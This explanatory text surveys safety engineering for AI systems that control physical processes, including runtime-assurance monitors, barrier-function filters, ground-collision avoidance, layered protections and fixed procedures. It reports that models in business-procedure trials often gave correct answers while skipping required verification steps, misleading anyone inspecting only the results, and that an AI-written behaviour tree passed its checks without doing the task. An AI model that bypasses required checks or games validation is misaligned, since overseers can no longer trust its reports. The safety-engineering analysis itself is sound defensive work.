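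Every limit also blocks some correct actions. If a flood means that the plant needs 3.0 milligrams of chlorine instead of 1.8, the 10% limit alone would spread the increase over six adjustments, or an hour and a half. But the cumulative limit stops the increase at 2.16 after two adjustments, until a person approves a new reference value. A person may have time to do that during the four hours that water spends in the storage tank, but if nobody responds, the limit leaves the town with too little chlorine. The designer has to plan what happens when the system stops at a limit as carefully as the limit itself, because a stationary robot may block a fire exit, and a car that stops at the edge of its permitted area may be in a traffic lane.

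These stoppages create pressure to widen the limits. In the earlier example of a daily plan, the model generated 100 requests a year to leave the approved range, and 0.8 serious errors a year got through if the operator missed 10% of the serious errors in those requests. If a wider range cut the requests to 20 but raised the number of serious errors inside the range from 0.5 to 2 a year, the total getting through would rise to about 2.2. The operators would notice fewer interruptions within weeks, but the first additional serious error would take about nine months on average to appear, and by then the wider range might look like a success.

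Boeing had a reason to widen MCAS's limits, as most people who widen a limit do. But the House Transportation Committee reports that some certification documents were never updated to describe the expansion to low speeds, which made it harder for the regulator to see what had changed. A plant that widens a limit should repeat the hazard analysis for the new range and record who approved the change.

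### When permitted actions combine into harm

A system can obey every limit on its individual actions and still cause harm. Opening a tank's inlet is safe, and so is closing its outlet, but doing both for long enough makes the tank overflow. ASD warns that software agents may chain actions in sequences that nobody anticipated, turning minor errors into major ones. Engineers could use a simulator to test every five-step sequence of 4 commands, since there are only 4⁵ = 1,024, but 20 commands allow 3.2 million, without counting differences in the values and timing of each command.

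Shortening the list of permitted commands therefore helps more than it might seem to. Engineers can also divide the commands between systems, so that the model that controls the inlet has no access to the outlet. One model then can't make both mistakes, but two models could still make one each. An interlock, a rule in the controller that blocks one action while another is in effect, would prevent that combination. For example, the controller could keep the inlet shut while the outlet is closed and the tank is nearly full. However, engineers can only write such rules for the dangerous combinations they foresee.

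Limiting the result avoids much of this difficulty. If a float switch closes the inlet whenever the water reaches a certain height, the engineers don't need to know which sequence of commands filled the tank. The cumulative dose limit works the same way, because it applies to the total dose from all the adjustments. Where several machines share a resource, the limit should apply to their combined use of it. If two hundred home batteries each charge at their limit of 5 kilowatts, together they draw a megawatt, which could overload the local transformer.

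This answer works only when a sensor can measure the harmful result in time. Sensors can usually do this for water levels, temperatures and electrical loads, but not for the leak of private invoices in Hossain and colleagues' example, because nothing in the final message revealed it. The objection is much harder to answer for software agents with broad access than for a machine with a few commands and a measurable physical state. For these agents, the safest course is to withhold one of the permissions that the harmful combination needs, even if each is useful on its own.

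## Independent safety layers that override the system

A fixed limit on the chlorine dose has to allow for floods, so it is loose on most days. A safety layer can be stricter because it predicts the result of the AI system's next action in current conditions and overrides the action if that result would be dangerous. Most safety layers are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or even prove correct, unlike the AI reviewers that check coding agents' commands. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

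### The Simplex design

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex design, the best-known form of runtime assurance. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines which controller is used.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. The program is fast, but nobody has managed to prove that it works. A small piece of trusted software lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one quick pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list.

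Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The Simplex monitor only has to check whether the trusted controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

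The design protects the machine only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt or delay the simple part. A trusted controller that shares an overloaded computer with the AI model may be correct and still act too late.

Engineers traditionally had to prove in advance that the trusted backup controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, such a system provably prevented collisions within groups of simulated F-16s even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

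### Switching while recovery is still possible

A machine can satisfy every safety rule when it is already too late to prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The paper therefore defines a state as safe only if the machine can keep satisfying the rules from then on, given its actual brakes and steering. The monitor has to switch to a backup controller before the machine leaves the set of safe states.

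Or's warehouse robot shows how little time a safety layer may have to act. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, made up of 0.30 metres before the brakes act, 0.45 metres of braking and a 0.20-metre margin. The pallet leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. If the robot is moving slowly and the planner proposes 1.2 metres per second, the monitor refuses the command and the robot does not speed up.

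But suppose the robot is already moving at 1.2 metres per second when the pallet comes into view 0.8 metres ahead. The trusted controller can only brake, and the robot stops after 0.75 metres, 5 centimetres from the pallet. If the switch to this controller took another tenth of a second, the robot would need 12 more centimetres to stop and would hit the pallet.

Many monitors check whether recovery is possible by simulating the backup manoeuvre several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this copes well with changing surroundings, but that small errors in the measurements or the model matter more the further ahead the simulation runs. Engineers can instead calculate the safe states in advance, which is practical for a simple machine but can become impossible for a complicated one. They also have to decide when to return control to the AI system. If it regains control the instant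 the danger passes, it and the backup controller may alternate rapidly and wear out the motors.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

A switch to the trusted controller discards everything the AI system was trying to do. A safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires, by replacing it with the nearest safe one. For the warehouse robot, the filter finds the highest speed *v* at which the robot could stop within 0.8 metres:

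0.25*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.8, so *v* ≈ 1.04 metres per second.

The robot continues towards its pallet at 1.04 metres per second instead of 1.2, and the filter lowers the speed further as the gap closes.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a formula that measures how far the machine is from danger. The filter accepts a command only if

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

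Here *x* is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and *u* is the command. The barrier function *h*(*x*) is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and *α* is a positive number (in the general theory, it can be a function) that sets how fast the machine may approach the edge. The closer the machine gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go any further. If the machine starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition, it stays safe.

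In a simplified version of the warehouse robot, *h* is the clearance minus the 0.2-metre margin, and the command is the speed *v*. Driving forward reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α* × *h*. With 0.8 metres of clearance, *h* is 0.6 metres. If *α* is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.6 metres per second, and at up to 0.3 metres per second once *h* has fallen to 0.3 metres.

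If *α* were 2 per second, the filter would allow 1.2 metres per second, the speed that the stopping-distance check rejected. The robot would have to slow by 2.4 metres per second every second to keep meeting the condition, but its brakes can slow it by only 1.6. The mathematical guarantee depends on the machine being able to do what the filter commands, so engineers have to choose *α* and *h* to suit the real brakes.

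### Filters around robot foundation models

Robot foundation models, a newer kind of model that turns camera images into movements, have no built-in guarantee against collisions, so researchers have recently begun to put filters around them. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter that keeps a robot arm's gripper away from the obstacle most likely to be in its way. They also created SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with objects placed where the arm is likely to hit them.

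*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The paper compares the two filters across 1,600 runs of SafeLIBERO, using the robot model π0.5.

| | No filter | Hu and colleagues' filter | Wilkinson and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Runs that completed the task | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
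| Runs that did both | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Both filters made the robot safer and more successful overall, partly because a collision often ruins the task. However, the second filter's extra protection reduced completion in tasks that varied the object to pick up, from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with it. The model sometimes kept reaching for something that the filter would not let it touch, without switching to another approach. Even so, the share of these runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

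The second filter has a mathematical proof, but the robot still collided in almost 9% of runs. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. The proof assumes that the filter has accurate positions for all objects. They also ran the filter on a real arm, which completed two pick-and-place tasks without a collision while a person and a ball got in its way. This shows that the filter is fast enough for real equipment, but two tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate.

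The warehouse robot's outdated map breaks the same assumption. If the map shows 5 metres of clear aisle, the monitor compares 0.95 metres with 5 metres and approves the speed. A better monitor subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the clearance, as Or recommends, and increases the allowance as the map gets older. Eventually the allowance uses up the clearance, and the robot has to stop or look again.

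In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stale information by adding moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. One filter received the exact position of an obstacle at the start of each run and no updates. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 71% of runs with this filter, barely below the 76% without a filter. When a tracker updated the positions at every step, collisions fell to 27%.

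Filters that interpret the scene from images also have trouble. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that follow a written safety rule, such as to avoid a particular object. In two tasks where the filters had to find the obstacle in camera images, the robot collided in 46% to 72% of trials. For now, a filter with a reliable distance sensor offers much better protection than one that depends on a second AI model to interpret the scene.

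### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The strongest evidence from real operations comes from a safety layer that overrides human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to continually predict the path an emergency recovery would take. If that path is about to enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

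In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognized the danger and ordered a recovery three times by radio, but the student could not respond and the instructor had no way to take control. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft's automatic safety system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

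Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated and probably come from different years. The laboratory, also a developer, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The saves are real events, but counting them depends on judging that each pilot would not have recovered alone. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy now plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

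The design's first priority was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere with the pilot, and the third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to make the system wait until the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery is possible. An alert pilot would already have acted by then.

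The record of Auto GCAS shows that a simple layer can save an aircraft from errors that nobody predicted, and it can do so without identifying whether a person or an AI system made them. But Auto GCAS has an unusually easy sensing problem because terrain rarely changes, so it can use a stored map. In a busy warehouse, such a map would be dangerously out of date because people and objects keep moving.

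### Keeping robots away from people

Industrial robot standards deal with moving people through speed-and-separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between a robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops if the person comes too close. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this method, which used to be in a separate technical specification. The minimum distance is

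*separation = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + braking distance + allowances*

The calculation includes the person's movement from detection until the robot has stopped. Designers usually assume that the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, unless they have better information. The allowances cover measurement errors and how far an arm can reach into the area before the sensor detects it.

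A different standard covers driverless warehouse trucks, but the same sum shows how much a moving person changes the problem. Or's robot takes 1 second to stop from 1.2 metres per second, counting its 0.25-second delay. If its 0.2-metre margin serves as the allowance, it needs

1.6 × 1 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 2.55 metres,

compared with 0.95 metres for a pallet. If the position data were half a second old, the person and the robot could together have closed the gap by another 1.4 metres.

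The standard also sets reliability requirements for the sensors and circuits that perform this function, so a designer cannot simply reuse the camera and model that steer the robot. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion article, also argues for keeping safety systems separate from AI navigation. A robot that meets the standard keeps its calculated distance, but this does not show how many injuries the method prevents. There is no count of prevented injuries here comparable to the count of saved pilots.

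### Layers of protection

A plant can put several independent safeguards between an error and the harm it might cause. Process engineers estimate their combined effect with layers-of-protection analysis. They multiply the number of dangerous events a year by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed.

The fictional water plant expects 3.5 serious dosing errors a year. Suppose that it adds a safety layer that cuts off the chlorine pump and starts a backup when the measured chlorine level becomes dangerous. If this layer fails 1% of the time, the number of serious errors that get through is

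3.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 a year, or one every 29 years.

The 1% figure depends on maintenance as well as design. If the cut-off relay fails unnoticed about once every 50 years and staff test it once a year, each fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the relay is out of action about 1% of the time (0.5 ÷ 50). With a test only every five years, that rises to 5%. The 1% figure also covers only errors that the layer's sensors can detect.

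An alarm can add another layer if an operator has time to respond. Analysts usually assume that this response fails one time in ten, following guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. With that layer, serious errors reach the water 0.0035 times a year, or about once every 290 years.

The 0.1 is a convention that applies only under certain conditions. The alarm must be clear and independent of whatever caused the problem, the operator must have training and a written procedure, and there must be enough time to act, commonly at least ten minutes. An alarm is easier to handle than the approval requests that 86% of Anthropic's testers got wrong, because it signals a problem. But if 49 out of 50 alarms are false, as in the earlier example of an automated reviewer, nobody should assume that the operator will respond correctly nine times in ten. If the operator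 misses half of the real alarms, the interval falls to 57 years.

A shared sensor does far more damage to the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that one serious error in ten comes from a drifting chlorine sensor, and that the AI model, the safety layer and the alarm all read that sensor. Those 0.35 errors a year pass through every layer. The total becomes

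0.35 + 3.15 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.353 a year, or one every 2.8 years.

That is about a hundred times as often as the original calculation predicted. Making the cut-off relay ten times more reliable would barely change the result. A second sensor of a different type, connected only to the safety layer and the alarm, would help much more. If it failed to reveal the drift one time in ten, the interval would return to about 26 years.

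Safety layers that look separate on a diagram can also fail together if they share power supplies, computers or maintenance staff. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed near Kunsan in South Korea after one navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight and navigation instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS also needs navigation data, and it is designed not to act when a supporting system has failed. This prevents it from steering a healthy aircraft into the ground, but it means one fault could disable both the pilot's instruments and the safety layer.

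Nuclear regulators try to prevent any links between a power station's safety systems and its control systems. Canadian rules require the two to be completely separate, as *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* explains. Separation also keeps the safety system small, which makes it easier to check.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A safety layer can detect a danger correctly and still respond in a way that makes matters worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

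Pulling over was a planned fallback, meant to keep the car from blocking traffic after a minor collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of one of its cameras. The software thus selected the fallback based on the same mistaken picture of the scene that made the fallback dangerous. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were in a case like this one.

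Staying still can also cause problems, as when Waymo cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout. After a collision with a person, though, blocking a lane is usually safer than moving, which can kill the person. If a car's software cannot determine what the car has hit, the car should therefore stay put until somebody has checked.

In many plants, an abrupt stop is itself dangerous. If a chemical reaction gives off heat, switching off the cooling pump along with everything else can make the reactor overheat and burst. Closing a valve quickly can break a pipe. If water moving at 1.5 metres per second in a steel pipe stops suddenly, it produces a pressure surge of roughly 15 bar, several times the normal pressure in a town's mains. Engineers therefore choose a safe state for each piece of equipment. When the power fails, a cooling-water valve might open while a fuel valve closes.

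Stopping an action partway can create risks that finishing it or never starting it would not. A robot arm that halts while lowering a load leaves the load hanging. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to exit each action, withdraw the robot's permission at random points during testing, and compare what it does with the approved exit. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

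At the water plant, switching off the chlorine pump would prevent an overdose but send untreated water towards the town. Repeating the last dose would be little better if that dose was wrong. A safer fallback is a simple controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the water flow, at the last rate a person approved, while an operator tests the water in the storage tank by hand. If the test shows a problem, the operator can close the tank's outlet and use another reservoir. Without a second reservoir, closing the outlet could leave fire hydrants dry and let dirty water seep into leaking pipes, so the operator might have to keep the water flowing and tell residents not to drink it.

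## Prescribed tasks: fixed steps, fixed choices and checks

A prescribed task limits an AI system to fixed steps and options, which gives it fewer chances to propose something dangerous. A safety layer acts only after the system has made such a proposal. The model still makes mistakes in a prescribed task, but each one is a wrong choice at a known point, where a program can check for it.

### Turning a goal into a procedure

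"Keep the water safe" doesn't tell a model which readings to trust, what it may change or when to give up. To make it a prescribed task, the designer has to define the state in which the system may start, split the work into steps and list the permitted results of each. Each step also needs a check, a rule for when to stop and someone to take over. At the fictional water plant, one 15-minute cycle might look like this:

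| Step | Who does it | Permitted results | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the start state | Program | Ready, not ready | Two chlorine sensors agree, and a person has approved today's reference dose | Keep the last approved dose, call the operator |
| Describe the river | AI model | Clear, muddy, algae, unsure | The label fits the reading from a separate cloudiness meter | Treat as "unsure", call the operator |
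| Choose a dose change | AI model | −10%, −5%, 0, +5%, +10% | A formula predicts a safe chlorine level in the tank | Try once more, then keep the dose and call the operator |
| Set the pump | Program | The chosen dose | A flow meter confirms the amount | Start the backup pump, call the operator |
| Confirm the result | Program | As predicted, not as predicted | The measured chlorine level is close to the prediction | Return to the approved dose, call the operator |

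The model makes two choices and conventional software does everything else. The model gets only one retry because, if it could keep proposing doses, it might eventually propose a wrong one that passes a flawed check. Without the "unsure" option, it would have to assign an oil spill to one of the other three categories, even though none fits.

Office tasks can be prescribed in the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) replaced the instruction to find the relevant data with a list of named database tables and a ban on inventing figures. It also replaced "Produce a report" with a fixed file name, set of columns and destination, all of which a program can check.

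Fixing only the order of the steps leaves an agent free to choose the inputs to its tools, such as the dose for a chlorine pump, and these inputs vary more than the order. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) cites tests of six models on 19 tasks, in which repeated runs used tools in much the same order (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical) but gave them less consistent inputs (0.69).

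### How errors compound

Suppose a job has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently and a single wrong step ruins the job, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To succeed nine times in ten, the system would have to get 99.9% of steps right. Some jobs tolerate more errors. The water plant can correct a slightly wrong dose in its next cycle, but a robot that drops a vial at step 12 cannot continue.

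Splitting a job into steps improves these odds only if a program checks the steps and catches errors before later steps build on them. If the checks catch nine errors in ten and the system repeats the steps that failed, about 0.1% of steps stay wrong and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

Sometimes no program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The designer can then have the model attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. Even if wrong attempts always agree with one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are:

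3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of success over 100 steps is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%, but this takes three times as many calls to the model. The vote has to come before the action, since a robot can't pour a chemical three times and keep the best result.

The 97% also depends on the three attempts failing independently. If one error in five has a cause that all three attempts share, such as an ambiguous instruction, the chance of success falls to 80%. If half the errors have a shared cause, it falls to 60%, and if all of them do, voting doesn't help and the chance returns to 37%.

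Using different models for the three attempts helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

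Voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose the correct answer. Voting helps with random errors but not with shared ones, such as a common misconception or an error that comes from three attempts reading the same drifting chlorine sensor.

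### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took decomposition and voting to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that attempted the whole puzzle by themselves had failed beyond about eight disks, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work.

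In the experiment, each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returned its move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. For every move, the software kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and has only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

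1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ).

When the model answered briefly, it got about one step in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, about 1,000 of the million moves would have been wrong without voting. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to be chosen, the wrong one is chosen about once in a billion steps.

The software also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), without trying to repair it. Such answers tended to come from faulty reasoning, and they made it more likely that two votes on the same move would both be wrong.

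Every move was correct. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they tested. One step took 18 votes to settle because the model repeatedly read a list of disks from the wrong end. Errors on that step were clearly not independent, and a few more wrong votes in a row could have ruined the run.

The run needed more than three million calls to the model. The lead required for a reliable vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs little more than ten times as much. Giving each call more steps is far more expensive, because a long answer is rarely entirely correct. By the paper's formula, if a model gets each step right 99% of the time, finishing the puzzle with 95% reliability would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times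 as much with 1,000 moves per call.

The puzzle is a favourable case. The prompt gave the strategy, the position was always known, and each move had one right answer. The moves were only text, so no physical action could go wrong. The errors were also close to independent, since two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps never failed at the same step. A short conventional program could have solved the puzzle at almost no cost, but the aim was to test whether models could carry out a long plan. The result is good evidence for splitting up long clerical procedures with clear rules, but weak evidence about choosing a chlorine dose, where the plant has to measure the state of the water after every step and no rule gives the right answer.

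### The main forms

Prescribed tasks differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Form | What the designer fixes | What the model decides | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The order of the steps | The content of one or two steps | Cases that no branch covers |
| Skill library | The actions a robot can take | Which action comes next | Skills that fail in new surroundings |
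| Behaviour tree | The actions and the ways to combine them | The tree, unless an engineer writes it | A valid tree for the wrong task |
| Checked plan | The rules a plan must satisfy | The whole plan | Rules that nobody thought to write |
| Operator's procedure | Nearly every action | Which part of the procedure applies | Complicated conditions |

The water procedure is a fixed workflow. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on running computer systems, describes how an organisation can develop such workflows over time. Agents first explore a new kind of problem. Once a solution has been shown to work, engineers turn it into a coded playbook that no longer calls a model, which also removes the model's running cost.

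Skill libraries came to prominence with SayCan, a system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). Its kitchen robot had a library of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the person's request, and a second model estimated how likely the skill was to work in the current scene. The robot multiplied the two scores and chose the skill with the highest result. If someone reported a spill and no sponge was in view, picking up the sponge might score 0.5 for usefulness but 0.1 for feasibility, giving 0.05. Finding a sponge might score 0.3 and 0.9, giving 0.27, so the robot would look for one first.

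Across 101 instructions, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time in a mock kitchen and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Execution got worse by much more than planning did, so engineers need to test a library's skills in the place where the robot will use them.

Newer systems often arrange the skills in a behaviour tree. *ORDER* (2026) explains that the controller sends a regular signal, called a tick, down from the root of the tree, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node works through its branches until one fails, and a fallback node tries alternatives until one succeeds. A robot looking for bread might have a fallback node that tries "search the pantry" and then "search the fridge", followed by a separate step, "pick up the bread". *CommandSwarm* (2026) points out that when a language model writes the tree,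 software can read it and reject it if it contains a forbidden action.

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) built such a check in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*. The robot's software supplies a list of skills, the permitted types of node and templates for common patterns. A coding agent writes the tree, and a conventional program rejects any tree that names an unknown skill or gives a skill an invalid setting before it runs. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system completed 106 of 110 simulated tasks. With Gemma 4, a much smaller model that runs on a local computer, it completed 55 without the templates and 91 with them. Both models also did well on most of 14 tasks with a real wheeled robot, where the templates made little difference.

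A program can check more than the names of the skills. The tool BehaVerify (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a behavior tree satisfies a rule about the order of events, such as never opening the gripper above a person. Its developers have used it with several autonomous robots.

Laboratories check plans in a similar way. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) report in *From Prompts to Protocols* that their agent, with automated validation and error correction, wrote 97% of protocols successfully at the first attempt in three simulated laboratories. Converting imperfect protocols is harder. In *LabCompiler* (2026), a leading model assigned only 63% of steps to the machine or person that experts had chosen.

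Nuclear power stations rely on detailed written procedures, which some control rooms now display on screens. According to *AutoGraph* (2025), these digital versions still handle complicated conditions poorly, and many suit human readers better than machines. *NuHF Claw* (2026) lists the steps of a power reduction for an AI support agent, including each mouse click and each number to type. This leaves the agent almost nothing to interpret, but a click at fixed screen coordinates could press the wrong button after someone rearranges the display.

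### Fixed procedures compared with free-running agents

In the largest recent comparison, which comes from office software, Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials of business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods. Four models received either the whole procedure at the start or one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the model reported completing the current one.

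| | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that followed the procedure | 76–95% | 95–99% |
| Trials with a correct answer but most of the required tools unused | 2.1–4.5% | 0.2–0.3% |

When given every step of a procedure for checking businesses' identities at once, each model bypassed the procedure in 31% to 49% of its correct answers. An inspector who saw only the answers would have thought the models were doing the checks. A model that guesses well on ordinary businesses may still miss the fraudulent ones that the checks are meant to find.

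When the smallest model got one step at a time, it followed the procedure and answered correctly 6.5 percentage points more often. The three more capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy, because they could no longer look ahead or correct an earlier step. The test for following the procedure was lenient, since a model passed if it used at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required every tool, two of the more capable models did slightly worse with single steps (84% against 87%, and 83% against 89%).

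*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) fixed more of the task by running an expert's procedure as ordinary code that called the model only for bounded pieces of work. The system passed 35.6% of test tasks, compared with 18.0% for the best earlier agent using the same model, and cut violations of the task's constraints from 275 to 11. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks still failed, but seldom by breaking a rule, which is a much worse kind of failure in a plant.

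Direct comparisons on physical equipment are scarce. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes timeouts, safe ways to abort an experiment and checks before every command, but its developers have yet to validate them on hardware. The closest working example is a chemistry system that Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *La Agente Óptima*. An AI agent writes a fixed program that repeatedly chooses an experiment, performs it and records the result. Once the program is running, the agent steps in only when the results need interpreting or the plan needs changing. On one of the two laboratory platforms, separate software rejects conditions that the equipment can't handle, and a technician must confirm the vial layout before any chemistry begins.

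Over five days and 23 experiments on that platform, the system raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59%, at a lower cost and with much less starting material than a human-directed campaign. On the other platform, the agent detected and corrected a measurement that had failed partway through, which a fixed loop alone might well have missed. Both tests show that the combination works, but neither compared it with a free-running agent, so it is unclear how much of its reliability comes from the fixed part.

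### When the procedure is wrong

No designer can foresee every situation. If the water procedure covers 99% of settings, the other 1% comes to 350 settings a year, so the operator gets about one call a day. The operator can manage that until a flood makes every setting an exception. An agent free to choose its own steps might cope with the flood, but it might also choose a dangerous dose, and nobody could predict which. If a procedure stops when its start state is not met, the plant can at least prepare for that failure.

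A system can also fail by correctly following a faulty procedure. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse inspection task because its barcode checker was broken. The checker's answer depended on whether the order number was odd or even, rather than on whether the barcodes matched, so an agent that followed the procedure faithfully was wrong in 41% of cases. An agent that sees the whole procedure has some chance of working round such a fault, but an agent given one step at a time has very little. Similarly, a strict checklist makes people more consistent but worse at catching errors in the checklist.

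Faults in a fixed procedure are easier to find because they recur in the same place and leave a record. The step-by-step records exposed the barcode fault, and in another case they led to a repair in under a minute. But someone has to compare the results with reality. If the water plant's prediction formula were wrong, the check could give wrong results for all 35,040 settings a year, and the records would still show a long series of passes.

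Checks can also test the wrong thing. Salfity and colleagues gave their system ten requests that the robot had no skills for, and it declined only 50% to 70% of them. When asked to call the elevator, it produced a tree that drove to a location and waited. The tree passed the check because every action in it was valid, although none of them would have called the elevator. The water procedure ends by measuring the chlorine to avoid this weakness, since the flow meter would show the right amount of liquid even if the chemical tank contained plain water.

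The most serious objection to prescribed tasks is that stronger models may need less structure, and the loss of accuracy among the capable models supports it. *PUDA* (2026) takes this view. Its control system for automated laboratories lets agents choose experiments without a fixed workflow for each one, and restricts only the commands that reach the equipment to a set that people have reviewed. As models improve, the case for prescribed tasks will depend less on accuracy and more on whether operators need to know in advance what the system will do. Even the strongest model in Schabert and Peters's trials got 48% of its correct answers on the identity checks without carrying out the checks.

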